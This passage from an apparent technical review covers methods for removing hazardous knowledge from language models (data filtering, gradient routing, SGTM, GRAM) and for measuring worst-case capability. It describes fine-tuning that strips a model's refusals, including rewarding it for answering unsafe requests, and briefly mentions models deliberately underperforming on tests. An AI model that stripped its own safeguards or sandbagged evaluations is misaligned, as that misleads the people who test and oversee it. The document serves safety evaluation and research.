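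Small increases in the error rate weakened the filter a lot at first, and further increases mattered less and less. This is partly because the amount of missed text grows by a smaller factor when the error rate is already high. Suppose a corpus has 1.5 billion medical tokens. A filter that misses 1% of them leaves 15 million in the training data, and one that misses 10% leaves 150 million, ten times as many. Going from 10% to 20% only doubles the amount.

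Randomly flipping labels is a somewhat artificial test, since real classifiers make systematic mistakes. For example, a classifier might recognise almost all cardiology text but miss most toxicology text. A model trained on the filtered text could then answer toxicology questions well even though the classifier's overall error rate was low.

Starting the filter late also lets forget-domain text through. When Rathi and Radford left the first 40% of training unfiltered, the filter was about ten times less effective.

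Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, help to explain why the material a filter misses matters, and why filtering has a larger effect on better models. They trained chess models on game records and withheld one skill, replying legally to check, by masking the loss on moves made while in check. Rathi and Radford also masked the loss, but in chess a program can label every move without error, so researchers can leave in exactly the fraction of these moves that they want.

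They compared each restricted model with an unrestricted one that was equally good at predicting the rest of the game. Restricting the skill multiplied the odds of choosing a legal reply over one that leaves the king in danger by

(f + τ) / (1 + τ)

Here f is the fraction of the skill's training examples that remain, and τ measures how much the rest of the data contributes to the skill, relative to the skill's own examples. As the models improved, τ fell from about 0.15 to about 0.014.

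With a perfect filter, f is 0, so the odds fall to 13% of the unrestricted model's early on and to 1.4% later. This matches Rathi and Radford's finding that filtered models fall further behind as they scale. If the filter misses 3% of the examples, the odds fall to 16% early on and to 4.3% later. Missing that 3% barely changes the odds for a weak model but triples them for a better one. Models trained with 3% of the examples left in also needed only a quarter as much further training to restore the skill as models trained with none.

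The formula worked without adjustment for this chess skill and for recalling capital cities in a 7-billion-parameter language model. Other skills followed the same pattern only after Marosi and Antal fitted extra parameters, so the exact numbers may not apply to medicine.

Even if every label is correct, a model can use text about other subjects to learn some of the skill that a filter is meant to remove. Marosi and Antal also trained models only on games in which no check ever occurred. When these models encountered a check for the first time, they ranked the player's actual move highest among the legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for unrestricted models.

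### Filtering too much on purpose

A developer with a mediocre classifier can lower its threshold so that it flags anything remotely suspicious, which raises recall but lowers precision. In the invented corpus of 10 billion tokens, such a filter might remove half of all the text, including 99% of the medical tokens. Its precision would be only about 30%, but it would leave just 15 million medical tokens and about 5 billion of the 8.5 billion other tokens.

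Rathi and Radford tested this approach with loss masking on models of up to 521 million parameters. In large enough models, the more aggressive filters came closer to the goal of high medical loss and low loss elsewhere. Their explanation is that these models can learn the retain subjects from the remaining text but have almost nothing from which to learn medicine.

However, models trained with aggressive filters did worse in all areas than models of the same size trained with milder ones. Developers would have to make up for this with a larger model and more computing power, and those already short of good training text might not be able to spare what the filters remove.

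It is also uncertain whether the approach works for much larger models. Rathi and Radford concede that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses, so filtering might become less effective again beyond some size. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. The chess results suggest that they do, at least for recall. Some other training methods are less affected by missing labels because they control where in the network a model stores what it learns.

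But high recall is not always the right choice. Glarou and Jaggi used some of the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. At 1.03 billion parameters, restoring the medical loss then took 20 times as much fine-tuning as it did after document filtering alone. Using a harmless document as a negative example does more damage than deleting it, because the model is trained to get worse at predicting it. So they used a strict threshold for choosing negative examples, with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.51, and a looser one for deciding what to delete.

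### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

One objection to filtering is that a model may need to know about a danger to refuse to help with it. A filtered model that can't recognise a dangerous question might try to answer it and make something up, as the models above did with botulism.

Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions and answer other requests normally. They then tried the models on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more of the other requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused other requests almost as often as health questions.

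The doubling also means that the unfiltered model refused at most half of the health questions. The refusal training was light, so a company that trained its models more thoroughly might see a smaller difference. Still, removing medical knowledge did not prevent the model from learning to refuse medical questions.

Rathi and Radford think that the model learns to separate words it has been trained on from words it has not. Medical terms are unfamiliar to a filtered model, which makes it easy to train the model to refuse them. If this is right, the model should be poor at telling one removed subject from another, because both are unfamiliar. They tested this by training classifiers on the activations of 61-million-parameter models. Classifiers for the token-filtered models separated medical from non-medical text about as well as those for the unfiltered model, but were much worse at separating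 neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore probably teach a token-filtered model to refuse everything in the removed domain, but not to treat one part of it differently from another.

By contrast, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) found that filtering toxic text, such as insults and hate speech, out of training data makes a model produce less of it but also makes the model worse at recognising it.

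Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further by deliberately adding toxic text. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text and added different amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content, so that 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data. Models trained on more 4chan text recognised toxicity better, and their own output was more toxic at first. But the toxicity was also easier to remove. When the researchers shifted the models' activations away from toxicity during generation, models trained on some 4chan posts became less toxic than the model trained only on clean text. Adding more 4chan text helped only up to a point, and the researchers do not recommend a share as high as 25%.

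Rathi and Radford argue that the two sets of findings are compatible. Toxic text mostly consists of ordinary words used in a harmful way, so a model trained on clean text has seen the words but not that use of them. It therefore can't rely much on unfamiliarity to recognise toxic text, and needs examples to learn the difference. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest that filtering provides lasting protection against unwanted scientific knowledge but not against toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues conclude that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

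Hazardous biology probably falls in between. Much of it uses technical vocabulary that a token filter can remove, which should make it easy to teach the model to refuse. But a request can also describe a dangerous procedure in everyday laboratory terms that the filter left in, and a model that relies on unfamiliar words to recognise what to refuse would be less likely to refuse it. Rathi and Radford's refusal test does not cover this case, because it compared health questions with requests on entirely different subjects.

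## Confining a capability to parts of the network that can be deleted

A filter removes only the text it detects, and training on the text it misses can affect any part of the network. In gradient routing, the developer keeps the forget-domain text in the training data but restricts most of the learning from it to a small, chosen group of parameters. After training, the developer deletes that group, which ideally removes most of the capability.

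### Choosing which parameters learn

A training program processes text in batches. For each batch, it measures the model's loss and calculates a gradient, which has one number for every parameter. This number is the rate at which the loss would rise if the parameter increased slightly. The program then moves each parameter a small step in the opposite direction:

θ_new = θ − η·g

Here θ is the parameter, g is its gradient and η is the learning rate, a small constant. If η is 0.01, a parameter of 0.50 with a gradient of 2 becomes 0.48.

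A mask multiplies each gradient by a chosen number before this step. If that number is 0, the parameter stays at 0.50. A program that reads a label on each batch can therefore let virology text change only 1% of the parameters. The other 99% are still used to predict the text, but training on it doesn't change them.

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and an MLP, a block of neurons (often several thousand) that processes each position separately. The network adds together the outputs of the heads and neurons, so it still runs if a developer deletes a few of them.

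### Expand, route, ablate

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the general method. Training programs calculate gradients by working backward through the network from the loss, which is known as backpropagation. Cloud and colleagues put an adjustable weight on each connection along the way:

G(v) = Σ α(v, u) · G(u) · ∂u/∂v

G(v) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of component v, and the sum runs over every component u that takes this output as input. The weight α(v, u) can differ from one piece of training text to the next. If all weights are 1, the formula gives ordinary backpropagation. A weight of 0 stops the learning signal from reaching earlier components through that connection.

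To remove a capability, the team used three steps:

1. Expand: add new neurons with random starting values to some of the layers.
2. Route: train the model from scratch on all the text. On chosen tokens in forget-domain text, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, to zero or even below it.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons and briefly fine-tune the model on retain text to repair the damage.

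The team tested the three-step method on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget domain was any story that mentioned trees, forests or woodland, about a fifth of the total. When all of these stories had labels, data filtering resisted retraining on 64 forget-domain stories best. When some labels were missing, the three-step method outperformed filtering both before and after retraining. But it made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text it routed.

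Cloud and colleagues explain the advantage with an effect they call absorption. Once the new neurons have learned from labelled forest stories, they also help to predict unlabelled ones. This leaves less error for the original neurons to correct, so they learn less about forests. DEMix, which has a separate part of the network for each topic, did not show this effect. It sends unlabelled forest stories only to the part for retained text, so the forest part does not help to predict them.

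Absorption can also extend to related words. In a 303-million-parameter model, the team routed only the token "California" to a single position in the model's activations. After training, that position was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

Their largest test used a 700-million-parameter model and routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons at first damaged the model generally, raising the loss by 1.69 on WMDP's forget-domain papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The team then trained the model for 32 steps on web text to repair it, and briefly retrained it on two forget-domain papers. This left the loss 0.18 above its original level on the forget-domain papers and 0.03 above it on web text. The increase on the forget-domain papers was still 0.17 when the team excluded the 20 routed tokens from the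 measurement, so the model had lost more than those 20 words. However, two papers are a very small retraining set.

### Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) changes where the mask applies. Its method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), calculates all gradients normally and then sets those of the protected parameters to zero. The parameters that may learn therefore get the same gradients as in ordinary training, whereas blocking a connection would distort them. SGTM also stops forget-domain text from changing the weights that carry a protected neuron's output to the rest of the model, which could still happen in the earlier method.

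SGTM reserves some heads and neurons in every layer as forget parameters and divides the training text into three groups:

- On text labelled as forget, the whole network makes the prediction but only the forget parameters learn.
- On text labelled as retain, the program switches the forget parameters off, so that the others learn to work without them.
- On unlabelled text, the whole network predicts and learns as usual.

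After training, the developer sets the forget parameters to zero.

The first experiment used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. The model had 64 million parameters, and the team reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish. To simulate a classifier's misses, they moved some of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled group. When 1% of the Spanish stories were missed, SGTM removed Spanish almost as thoroughly as a perfect filter did. The SGTM model was about as good at English as a model trained on imperfectly filtered data and stopped after 80% of its training.

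To measure how much Spanish reached the rest of the network, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. After deletion, an SGTM model trained with 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000. Dividing 965,000 by 144 million gives a "leakage" of 0.7%. For a filter, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

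Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but that range is very small. Spanish is also an easy case because most Spanish words don't occur in English text, whereas biology shares most of its vocabulary with other subjects.

The second experiment therefore removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's topic classifier supplied the labels, and biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. The team compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Deleting parameters can make a model assign almost no probability to certain words, which inflates the loss, so before measuring it the team trained a small correction for each word in the vocabulary.

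The table shows, as a percentage, how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to match each restricted model. A negative number means it would need more.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| SGTM | 99 | 38 | 5 |

Like Rathi and Radford's compute slowdown, these figures come from a series of unfiltered models of different sizes, so they aren't comparable to Roland and colleagues' compute ratios. The 99% figure for SGTM is an extrapolation, since the smallest model in the series used almost 2% of the largest one's compute. The models trained on filtered data did better than the unfiltered model on general knowledge because the team replaced the removed articles with more general text.

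SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. But the weak filter removed nearly as much biology and did far less damage to those subjects. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that these results make filtering look practical, but like Rathi and Radford, they worry that this may not hold for much larger models. They also compared versions of each model saved during training, and at equal loss on retained text, SGTM always had the higher biology loss.

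Next, they fine-tuned the models on an equal mix of biology and other articles until each predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model. This took 50 steps, or 13 million biology tokens, for RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles internal activity. It took 325 steps for the weak filter and 350 steps, or 92 million biology tokens, for SGTM, which was seven times as many as for RMU but the same as for the strict filter.

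Some of that durability might come from SGTM's slightly worse general performance. To check, the team fine-tuned filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge was similar to SGTM's. SGTM took about as many steps to relearn biology as the model trained with the weak filter. Its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the knowledge was easy to bring back.

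Before the deletion, an SGTM model still has its forget parameters, so a developer could in principle give that version to approved users. But with the settings above, that version was also poor at biology. An unfiltered model would have matched it with 85% less compute. With looser masking, an unfiltered model would have needed only 30% less compute to match the version before deletion, and 88% less to match the version after deletion, down from 99%.

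### A module for each subject

Roland and colleagues' method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds small blocks of neurons to the MLP in every layer, one for each restricted subject. The layer's output is

h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where h_in is the input, E₁ is the large core MLP, E₂ to E_N are the auxiliary modules, and each mᵢ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on, so m₁ is always 1. To remove a subject, the developer sets its m to 0 in every layer or deletes the module altogether.

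During training, the label on each batch determines which modules are on and which parameters are updated. The table uses virology as the example, and "core" means everything outside the modules, including the attention heads.

| Batch | Used for the prediction | Learns from the batch |
|---|---|---|
| General text, usually | Core | Core |
| General text, with probability p_cr | Core and one random module | Core and that module |
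| Virology, with probability p_as | Core and virology module | Core and virology module |
| Virology, otherwise | Core and virology module | Virology module only |

In the main experiments on real text in Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the general-purpose weights learned from about half of the virology batches, because p_as was 0.5. The paper simplifies when it describes these weights as frozen while the model learns from virology text.

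This probability, the auxiliary spread, is one of three settings that control the trade-off between isolation and performance. On children's stories, raising it from 0 to 1 increased the compute ratio from 0.88 to 1.04 on retained topics and from 0.90 to 0.97 on general stories, but also from 0.69 to 0.89 on removed topics. Even at a spread of 1, when the core learned from every batch, deleting the module still removed some of the capability.

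The second setting is core robustness, p_cr. At 0, the modules never see general text, and switching one on lowered the general ratio from 0.98 to 0.87. Between 0.4 and 0.8, the ratio was about 0.93 with or without a module. At 1, the core depended on having a module on, and its ratio without one dropped to 0.79.

The third setting, the auxiliary factor, determines how often the program draws batches from a restricted subject. Raising it strengthens the module but leaves less training time for general text, because total compute is fixed.

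### From alien stories to virology

Roland and colleagues first tried GRAM on two million children's stories covering 48 topics. They gave each of four restricted topics its own module and used the other 44 as general text. For comparison, they trained five models on filtered data, one on the general stories alone and four that each added one restricted topic.

One prompt began with a boy waking before dawn to a whirring sound outside his home. With the alien module on, the 26-million-parameter GRAM model continued the story with a small alien in the yard. With the module off, it continued with the boy seeing tiny robots working in the fields. The model trained on data with alien stories filtered out also produced a robot.

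The table gives average compute ratios. The last column shows the result after the team fine-tuned each model on 128 passages from every removed topic. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about forget-domain text.

| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
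| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA branching | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came within 0.02 of filtering in every column. MaxEnt's restriction almost disappeared after fine-tuning. When the team increased the number of modules from 4 to 20, the ratio on removed topics stayed between 0.65 and 0.74, compared with about 0.9 on retained topics.

Twenty topics are still broad categories. According to Roland and colleagues, Ghosal and colleagues developed a similar method called NULLs at the same time. It uses sparse masks to separate a large number of individual facts, but they tested this at only one model size. NULLs also lacks GRAM's limit on how much forget-domain text may change the shared parameters.

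The next experiment used real text and models with 800 million parameters. The general data was 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code each contributed about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The general papers went through the same conversion as the restricted ones, so that a model couldn't score well on virology just by learning how papers are formatted.

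GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering on general, retained and removed subjects. A developer can also partly switch on a module by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. As this number rose, virology performance improved steadily to a ratio of about 0.98, while general performance stayed the same.

To test recovery, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 512 passages from every removed subject, about half a million tokens, for up to 200 passes and kept the best result. GRAM and the filtered models resisted about equally well, while MaxEnt lost most of its effect. The test ranks the methods fairly but does not show how much training would restore the capability. O'Brien and colleagues used almost 600 times as many tokens against their filtered models. Roland and colleagues describe their budget as that of a limited adversary and expect some recovery with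 a larger one.

### Sixteen models from one run

Four modules that can each be on or off have 16 possible configurations. A developer who relied on filtering would have to train a separate model for each one. At the size used here, those models would have 12.8 billion parameters in total. The GRAM model has about 1 billion, because each module adds only 49 million to the original 800 million. Training it takes no more compute than a single ordinary run.

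The experiments cover six of the sixteen configurations: no modules, each module alone, and all four together. With all four on, the model was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, even though GRAM never turned on more than one module at a time during training. The ten configurations with two or three modules would probably work too, but the paper gives no results for them.

A company could run one such model and choose which modules each user gets, or delete the modules before releasing the weights. In either case, it would normally first turn the text predictor into an assistant through instruction tuning. Roland and colleagues haven't tested how this fine-tuning affects GRAM, and say it could strengthen or weaken the separation. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

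### Adding the capability to a filtered model

A developer can also make several models from one filtered model by training it on general text and then adding each restricted subject through fine-tuning. Roland and colleagues did this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a large weight matrix W, the adapter is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, and the model uses W + BA. In the 800-million-parameter model, W has 1,600 × 6,400 entries (about 10.2 million). With an inner dimension of 128, B and A together have about 1 million entries, about 10% as many as W.

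An advantage of this approach is that removing an adapter restores the base model, which never saw text labelled as restricted. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, LoRA did about as well as GRAM on retention, removal and resistance to fine-tuning, with the same training compute. On children's stories, LoRA removed more than GRAM did, but its low score on general stories suggests this was partly because the whole model was weaker.

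LoRA fell behind when the team switched on several adapters at once. Performance generally dropped on all subjects, because the adapters had been trained separately and their effects interfered when added together. A developer could train a new adapter for each combination, but that would give up much of the saving. Roland and colleagues also warn that their test favoured LoRA, because each subject had little text and an adapter might be too small to learn from much more.

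The difference seems to come from how the modules are trained rather than how they are built. In models of 100 million parameters, the team trained GRAM with adapters in place of neurons and fine-tuned small blocks of neurons on a filtered model. The results depended almost entirely on the training method. The team doesn't yet know why GRAM's modules combine better.

### Larger models

The team repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, always keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. Restricted text remained about 1% of the total. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size, and with all three methods the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew. The team could run each method only once at the two largest sizes.

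GRAM's result on virology at 5 billion parameters was unexpectedly high, and Roland and colleagues treat it with caution. Training programs often add up gradients from several small batches before each update. The way the team did this in the smaller GRAM models had weakened the modules, so they drew restricted text three or four times as often to compensate. For the largest model, they fixed the problem but kept the higher rate. In a separate test with 200 million parameters, the fix alone raised GRAM's ratio on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and hardly affected the removed ones.

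Larger models also recovered less of the removed capability after fine-tuning. Anthropic takes this to mean that getting around the protection became relatively harder and more expensive. But every model was fine-tuned on the same half a million tokens per subject. That was about 22% of the smallest baseline's training tokens on each restricted subject, and 0.2% of the largest's. Some of the apparent gain in resistance therefore comes from the test becoming weaker relative to the models. Measuring how many tokens each model needs to recover the capability fully would show whether resistance increases with size.

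### When half the labels are missing

All of these GRAM experiments relied on every batch having a correct label. In one more test, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data and trained models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled half as general text. GRAM switched on the core and all four modules for that half and updated them all.

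After the team removed all the modules, GRAM's compute ratio on the restricted subjects was 0.60, while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85. GRAM was slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 against 0.99 for filtering. Absorption is the likely explanation, and Shilov and colleagues found some direct evidence for it in their bilingual model. When they measured gradients without masking, Spanish text mainly affected the parameters reserved for Spanish.

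The test favoured GRAM in one way, because the program knew which text had no label. In practice, a classifier that missed a virology paper would label it as general text. The core would always learn from the paper, but with p_cr at 0.2 and four modules, the virology module would be on only 5% of the time, which leaves little opportunity for absorption. A developer would do better to label only the clear cases and leave anything doubtful unlabelled.

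The missing labels were also spread at random, so the virology module had labelled examples similar to most of what it needed to absorb. Roland and colleagues list non-random label errors as an open question. If a classifier missed nearly all papers on one family of viruses, the module would have to absorb those papers when almost all its labelled examples were about other viruses. The California experiment suggests that this kind of absorption can happen between closely related words, but nobody has tested it on a whole branch of a subject.

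## Measuring the most a model can do

After filtering or routing a subject, a developer has to find out what the model can still do. A low test score doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. In OpenAI's tests, its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 0 on long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model to comply and to do better at biology (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The fine-tuned model scored higher than human experts, who scored roughly 20%.

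A model's test score is a lower bound on its capability, provided the model got the score by doing the task and not by guessing or cheating. A model that answers wrongly may lack the ability, but it may also have refused, run out of time, lacked a tool it needed or deliberately underperformed. A developer who wants to show that a restriction worked would prefer an upper bound, but no test provides one. At best, testers can try harder to bring out a good performance, which researchers call elicitation, and see whether the score stops rising.

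### Prompts and worked examples

The easiest way to elicit more capability from a model is to change its prompt. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested this on hacking puzzles written for high-school students, in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text. An open-weight model with 32 billion parameters solved 58% of the puzzles in a single attempt. After each failure, the same model read the record of the failed attempt and added advice to the task description, then tried again.

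Rewriting the prompt was the most effective of the five methods compared. With a budget of eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, which cost less than $36, it raised the success rate by more than 40% relative to the baseline, to above 80%. Part of that gain came from the extra attempts, but rewriting the prompt also worked better than repeating one prompt as many times.

Worked examples are solved questions placed in the prompt to show the model what format and level of answer the tester wants. O'Brien and colleagues published the effect of worked examples on their filtered models only as a chart. Familiarity with the format probably explains little of that effect, since practice on multiple-choice questions had barely raised their models' scores.

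### The software around the model

Evaluators now test most models inside a harness, a program that gives the model the task, runs its tool calls and controls how much of its earlier work remains available to it. The harness can affect the results more than the prompt does.

ARC-AGI-3, a test made by the non-profit ARC Prize, consists of simple puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules by trying things. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did badly on it, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the poor result to the harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters.

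OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them off. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect in its own tests of a newer model, GPT-6 Astra.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports results from two harnesses on the same day. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features for keeping reasoning and summarising long records. The table gives the scores in per cent at each reasoning-effort setting.

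| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The best score with the Standard harness was 62.7%, at a cost of about $26,000. The best score with the adapter was 99.9%, at about $19,000. With the adapter, the model did better without any extra reasoning than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

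Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. Several news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet had made this mistake. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under equal conditions. The adapter score is a better measure of the most a model can do, because OpenAI offers those features to its customers. A tester who ran a restricted model only in a poor harness could easily mistake the harness's limits for the effect of the restriction.

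### More thinking time

A model produces tokens as it works on a long task, whether it is reasoning, writing code or issuing commands, and testers usually cap the number. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the cap on several tests to see how much it had limited models' performance. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. On maths and academic questions, with a cap of up to 5 million, the gain was about 22%. Models solved around 8% of AISI's own short hacking tasks only with 10 million tokens or more.

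A token cap reduces measured performance most on long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs grows with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The token cap also affects estimates of progress. AISI calculates how long a hacking task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. For the best current models, this was about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the higher cap than older ones, so the trend in task length over the past year was about 60% steeper with the higher cap.

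AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% from raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. Using the larger budget took no technical skill, so safety assessors can't assume that only experts would get this performance.

More tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. Wallace and colleagues found something similar in biology, where asking gpt-oss the same question many times and taking the most common answer did not raise its score.

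### When successes are rare

Suppose a restricted model fails a task in all 50 of a tester's attempts. If the attempts are independent and the true success rate is p, the probability of 50 failures is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The test therefore can't rule out a success rate of 5.8%. At that rate, someone who makes 100 attempts succeeds at least once with a probability of

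1 − (1 − 0.058)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9975

or 99.75%. A test with no successes at all is compatible with near-certain success for a user who tries twice as often as the tester did.

The 5.8% figure is an upper bound at this confidence level, and the true rate may be far lower. If the true rate were 0.1%, 100 attempts would produce at least one success only 9.5% of the time. But to show that the rate is no higher than 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 failures in a row.

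The calculation assumes repeated attempts at one task. If the model instead fails 50 different tasks once each, the bound applies to its average success rate across those tasks, and the model may still have a good chance of succeeding at one of them.

Testers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Wei and colleagues estimate it from a larger number of attempts, n, of which c succeeded:

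pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With one success in 12 attempts, pass@1 is 8.3% and pass@6 is 50%. With no successes, the formula gives 0 for every k, although 12 failures can't rule out a success rate of 22%. Reports of a pass@k of zero should therefore include the number of attempts.

A rare success is more useful in some tasks than in others. In hacking, attackers can usually tell when an attempt has worked, and with a private copy of the software they can start over as often as they like. On a live system, repeated failures may lock an account or alert the defenders. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of professional-level hacking puzzles. They thought this might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker working offline, but would probably deter someone trying to stay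 unnoticed on a live system. In biology, checking one answer may take weeks in a laboratory, so one good answer among hundreds of bad ones is much less useful.

### Fine-tuning for the worst case

Fine-tuning can get more out of a model than any prompt because it changes the parameters, and it doesn't always take much data. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 33 of its own successful attempts at hacking puzzles. The model then did better on new puzzles, without help from a person or a stronger model. Training for twice as long made its attempts more alike, which reduced the benefit of making several.

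Some of the ability that fine-tuning reveals was only hidden behind refusals. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) measures this by comparing a model's score before and after removing its refusals. The score is the share of dangerous questions the model answers multiplied by its accuracy on harmless questions about related subjects. A model with 60% accuracy that answers one dangerous question in ten would score 0.06, and 0.60 if it answered all of them after its refusals were removed. The gap between the two scores widened with model size in both model families tested, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The method may overstate the danger if a model is less accurate on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones.

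The most thorough published attempt to find a model's upper limit is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. OpenAI did the study because, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a risk assessment of an open-weight model should cover the versions an attacker could make. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of a few million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

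The team used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. Part of the training rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of general ability. For biology, the team also trained the model to use a web browser and to answer questions from several datasets. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles.

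The team compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. On four tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It remained below expert level at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the team had created training data for that task.

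Cybersecurity performance barely changed. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and web browsing seldom helped. Wallace and colleagues also tried training on a stronger model's solutions and choosing the best of several possible next steps, but none of these methods added more than four points. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time poorly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field.

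This is still a lower bound, though a much better one than the released model's score. Wallace and colleagues say their training data was limited and their tools were basic, and that someone else might get more out of the model. They also did not try further pretraining on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out, which is the most obvious way to restore what a filtered model is missing. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well the filter would hold up.

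The paper includes one indirect check on the effect of pretraining data. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining, but not in that of o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. After both models were trained in the same way not to refuse requests, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o4-mini. Halving the text therefore had no visible effect, which fits the earlier finding that a filter has to catch nearly everything to make much difference.

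### Scores that are too high

A score can also overstate what a model knows, in which case it isn't a useful lower bound. For example, some questions in WMDP-Bio can be answered through shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues looked for these shortcuts with three language models, which scored between 50% and 55% when shown only the answer options. All three models were right on 405 questions, compared with about 20 expected if they had guessed at random and independently.

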